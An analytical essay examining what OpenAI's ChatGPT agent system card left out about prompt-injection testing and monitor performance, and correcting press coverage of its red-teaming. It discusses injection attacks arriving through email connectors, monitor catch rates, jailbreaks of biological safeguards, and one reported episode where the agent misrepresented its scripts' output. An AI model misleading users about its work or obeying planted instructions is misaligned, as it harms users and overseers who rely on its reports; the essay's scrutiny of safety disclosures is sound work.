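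## What did the published account leave out, and what did the press get wrong?

OpenAI described the outside testing of ChatGPT agent against prompt injection in four sentences of its system card. It wrote that several cybersecurity organisations did the testing alongside its own red-teamers, that the results informed its defences, and that it was withholding the details. Someone deciding whether to connect a Gmail account could not find out who had tested the defences protecting their inbox, although the testers of the biological safeguards were public.

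### Missing figures on prompt injection

OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many there were, how many hours they spent, how many findings they made or how serious those findings were. All four of its scores cover the agent's two browsers, so none measures attacks that arrive through a connector. OpenAI also gives no figure for the whole defence, with monitors, filters and confirmations working together. It describes its list of defences as incomplete, so outsiders can't tell how many layers an attacker faced.

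Six months earlier, OpenAI had published several of these things for Operator.

| What OpenAI published | Agent: biological safeguards | Agent: prompt injection | Operator, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of outside testers | FAR.AI, UK AISI and US CAISI | None | 48 people and two firms |
| Hours of outside testing | 40 for FAR.AI | None | None |
| Number of findings | 16 submissions above OpenAI's thresholds, 7 universal attacks, 3 partial vulnerabilities | None | None |
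| Share of attacks the monitor caught | 83.8% for the reasoning monitor | None | 99% of injection attempts |
| Size of the injection tests | Not applicable | None | 31 scenarios for the model, 77 attempts for the monitor |
| Injection results with and without protections | Not applicable | None | 62% of scenarios succeeded with no protections, 23% against the final model |

OpenAI says it withheld attack details and changes to its defences to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". That is a good reason to keep working techniques secret, but not to withhold the number of hours or the names of the firms, which would not help anyone attack the agent. In biology, where a successful attack could do much more harm, OpenAI published counts and outcomes without the techniques. In September 2025, it reported more than 5,000 hours of testing of its biological safeguards. Its GPT-5 system card also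 gave a count of findings for connectors.

Other reasons might justify some of the omissions. The firms may have asked OpenAI not to name them. Publishing a separate score for each connector could help attackers choose a target, although OpenAI had already revealed that the visual browser resisted only 67% of attempts at one kind of data theft. A count of findings alone can also mislead, since one serious flaw may matter more than ten trivial ones.

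None of these reasons explains why the monitor score is missing. Operator's monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts, and OpenAI says Operator did not fall for that one. The monitor also wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in one day.

If the agent's monitors had caught 99% of the attacks that fooled the model in its hardest test, the failure rate would have fallen from 33% to about 0.3%, compared with about 7% if they had caught 79%. Because that difference is more than twentyfold, the unpublished monitor score could matter more to users than any score OpenAI published. However, the record of Operator's monitor might not have carried over to attacks through Gmail, because that monitor inspected screens and a connector delivers text.

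A score for connectors would also have been useful because resistance to attacks can vary greatly with the setting. In a 2026 comparison of developers' disclosures, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that attackers often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic had published results by setting, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 gave only benchmark scores.

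OpenAI's later reports supplied some of the missing information. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its injection exercises overstated attackers' success because it left out protections outside the model. TechRepublic similarly cautioned that the GPT-5.6 rates were not the probability of a breach in real use. The Gray Swan test of GPT-6 Astra, run with safeguards enabled, came closer to providing the figure missing from the 2025 account.

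### Stolen models and misaligned behaviour

The system card has one general paragraph on security controls. OpenAI says it restricts access, hardens its infrastructure, limits outgoing data, monitors for threats, and has teams to deal with intrusions and insiders. These controls protect customer data and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's monitors or account bans, so the biological safeguards depend partly on preventing theft.

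Under the Preparedness Framework, a model treated as highly capable needs strong security as well as safeguards against misuse. OpenAI wrote that it had activated the "associated safeguards", but did not explicitly say that its security met the required standard. It could have said whether it met that standard, and whether anyone outside the company had checked, without publishing the security details that companies have good reason to withhold.

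OpenAI also reports no dedicated tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving overseers, deliberately underperforming or pursuing goals nobody set, though it had run such tests on earlier models. The closest evidence in the card is SecureBio's test with a biological design program, in which the agent misrepresented its scripts' output. One episode can't show how often the agent misled its users.

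OpenAI tested whether Operator could acquire resources and get a language model running by itself, but does not report repeating the test on ChatGPT agent. Operator rented a suitable machine in 60% of attempts but never completed the other two main tasks, partly because it made mistakes reading long strings, such as access keys, from screenshots. ChatGPT agent had a terminal, which could have removed that obstacle, although OpenAI restricted its network access. Operator's failures are therefore weak evidence about what ChatGPT agent could do.

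### What MIT's index could establish

These omissions look less unusual beside those of other developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 widely used agents and found that only four, including ChatGPT agent, had an agent-specific system card. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. ChatGPT agent was also the only one of the 30 that cryptographically signed its web requests, which let websites verify that a visit came from the agent.

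The index records what companies disclose. Its compilers relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no experiments, so they could confirm that OpenAI had published a test but not whether a defence worked. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Only 23% replied at all, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

The index's entry for ChatGPT agent has "None found" under known incidents, although OpenAI had disclosed CAISI's successful attack in September 2025, more than three months before the index's cutoff. "None found" means only that the compilers found no public information. The attack was a test with no known victims, but Staufer and colleagues count reported security concerns together with incidents, so it arguably belonged in the entry.

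The entry could also mislead someone checking the agent's access to data. One field says the agent can use stored memories, while another correctly notes that OpenAI had disabled memory at launch. The entry also lists autonomy among the risks OpenAI evaluated, but the tests it gives under that heading measure coding and AI research. The index is useful for finding documents but not reliable enough to use in place of them.

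### Correcting the VentureBeat account

The day after the launch, VentureBeat published a long account of the testing, *How OpenAI's red team made ChatGPT agent into an AI fortress* (Columbus, 2025). It correctly reported that UK AISI had privileged access and that FAR.AI had warned of a single point of failure, but it treated the biological tests and the prompt-injection tests as one campaign.

| VentureBeat's account | What OpenAI reported |
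|---|---|
| Sixteen security researchers with PhDs had 40 hours to test the agent. | The 16 had doctorates relevant to biosafety, and OpenAI gives no hours for them. The 40 hours were FAR.AI's. |
| The 110 submissions ranged from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information. | All 110 came from the campaign against the biological safeguards. |
| The seven universal exploits included hidden web instructions and an attack through the Google Drive connector. | UK AISI's seven attacks were on the biological safeguards. OpenAI reports no attack through Google Drive. |
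| A two-layer monitor flags "suspicious content" and checks it for threats. | The first layer looks for biology, and the second decides whether the biological content is safe to show. |
| Red-team discoveries raised three injection scores, from 82% to 95%, 75% to 78% and 58% to 67%. | The lower scores belong to Operator 4o, an older product. |
| OpenAI found and fixed 16 critical vulnerabilities. | Sixteen submissions exceeded its risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each one or decided that its policy allowed the content. |
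| OpenAI treated the agent as highly capable in biology because of the red-teamers' findings. | OpenAI based the decision on accumulated gains in the models' abilities. |

The improvements VentureBeat reported are especially misleading because OpenAI published no test of the same agent before and after it changed the defences. VentureBeat also left out Operator o3, the more recent version of Operator, which outscored the agent on both data-theft tests. With Operator o3 included, the results are mixed and don't show steady progress.

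VentureBeat's explanation of the biology decision also confuses two kinds of evidence. It cites the 16 specialists who were looking for jailbreaks. But *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's Keren Gu as saying that the company judges High capability "before any safety controls". A jailbreak shows that a control failed, so it can't by itself show that the underlying model meets that threshold. Citing the outside experts who measured the model's abilities would have been closer to the truth, because their work did inform the decision.

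VentureBeat also credited those specialists with showing that the model could synthesise published literature on biological threats. That finding came from Signature Science, and VentureBeat left out that Signature Science also found no significant help with designing new threats.

VentureBeat's account of memory is similarly confused. It reported that OpenAI had disabled the feature to stop gradual data leaks that red-teamers had demonstrated. According to the system card, OpenAI disabled memory to defend against planted instructions. OpenAI discusses gradual leaks there as a biological risk, and does not report that any tester had stolen data from memory.

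VentureBeat also presented Watch Mode as a direct response to data-theft attempts in the agent's testing, although Operator already had it. The system card gives no repair times, so it doesn't support the claim that OpenAI's repair process fixed vulnerabilities within hours. In one later case, OpenAI fixed the weakness used in CAISI's attack within one business day.

Other sites repeated the errors or the framing. An AI-written summary of Columbus's article on a news aggregator misdescribed the submissions as "110 coordinated attack simulations" and praised a "groundbreaking 95% defense success rate". Within three weeks, *In-Depth Analysis* (2025), a blog post by the security company Penligent, also called OpenAI's work a "security fortress". OpenAI was more cautious about its own products. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that agent mode in its Atlas browser "expands the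 security threat surface".

### Why the confusion matters for connected accounts

A manager deciding whether employees may connect their company email might reasonably conclude from VentureBeat's account that the model stops 95% of attacks and that two monitors then catch most of the rest. At 96% for the first and 84% for the second, the monitors would together catch about 81% of the attacks that reached them (0.96 × 0.84), so only about 1% of all attacks would succeed (0.05 × 0.19).

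That 1% would be meaningless, partly because the 95% comes from a test of irrelevant instructions. In the harder data-theft test, the agent resisted only 67% of attacks. The two monitors also wouldn't normally help. An email that tells the agent to forward an invoice has nothing to do with biology, so the first monitor should let it through and the second would never examine it. OpenAI had separate monitors for prompt injection but published no score for them.

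VentureBeat's coverage could also alarm the manager for the wrong reason. OpenAI mentions Google Drive only as an example of data the agent could reach, but VentureBeat listed a Google Drive attack as leading to forced document leaks, with a success rate that was "not disclosed". This suggests that testers had carried out such an attack and that OpenAI was hiding the result. The published scores don't show whether the agent's connectors were safer or more dangerous than its browsers.

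OpenAI patched UK AISI's seven attacks before launch, which made it harder for a malicious user to get biological help but gave an honest user's inbox no known protection. The repair most relevant to connected accounts followed CAISI's attack. OpenAI made it after launch, and it appears in neither the system card nor VentureBeat's account. In its 2026 comparison, VentureBeat advised companies to ask every vendor for attack success rates in each setting where an agent works. A company that asked this about ChatGPT agent would have found that the connector score was missing.
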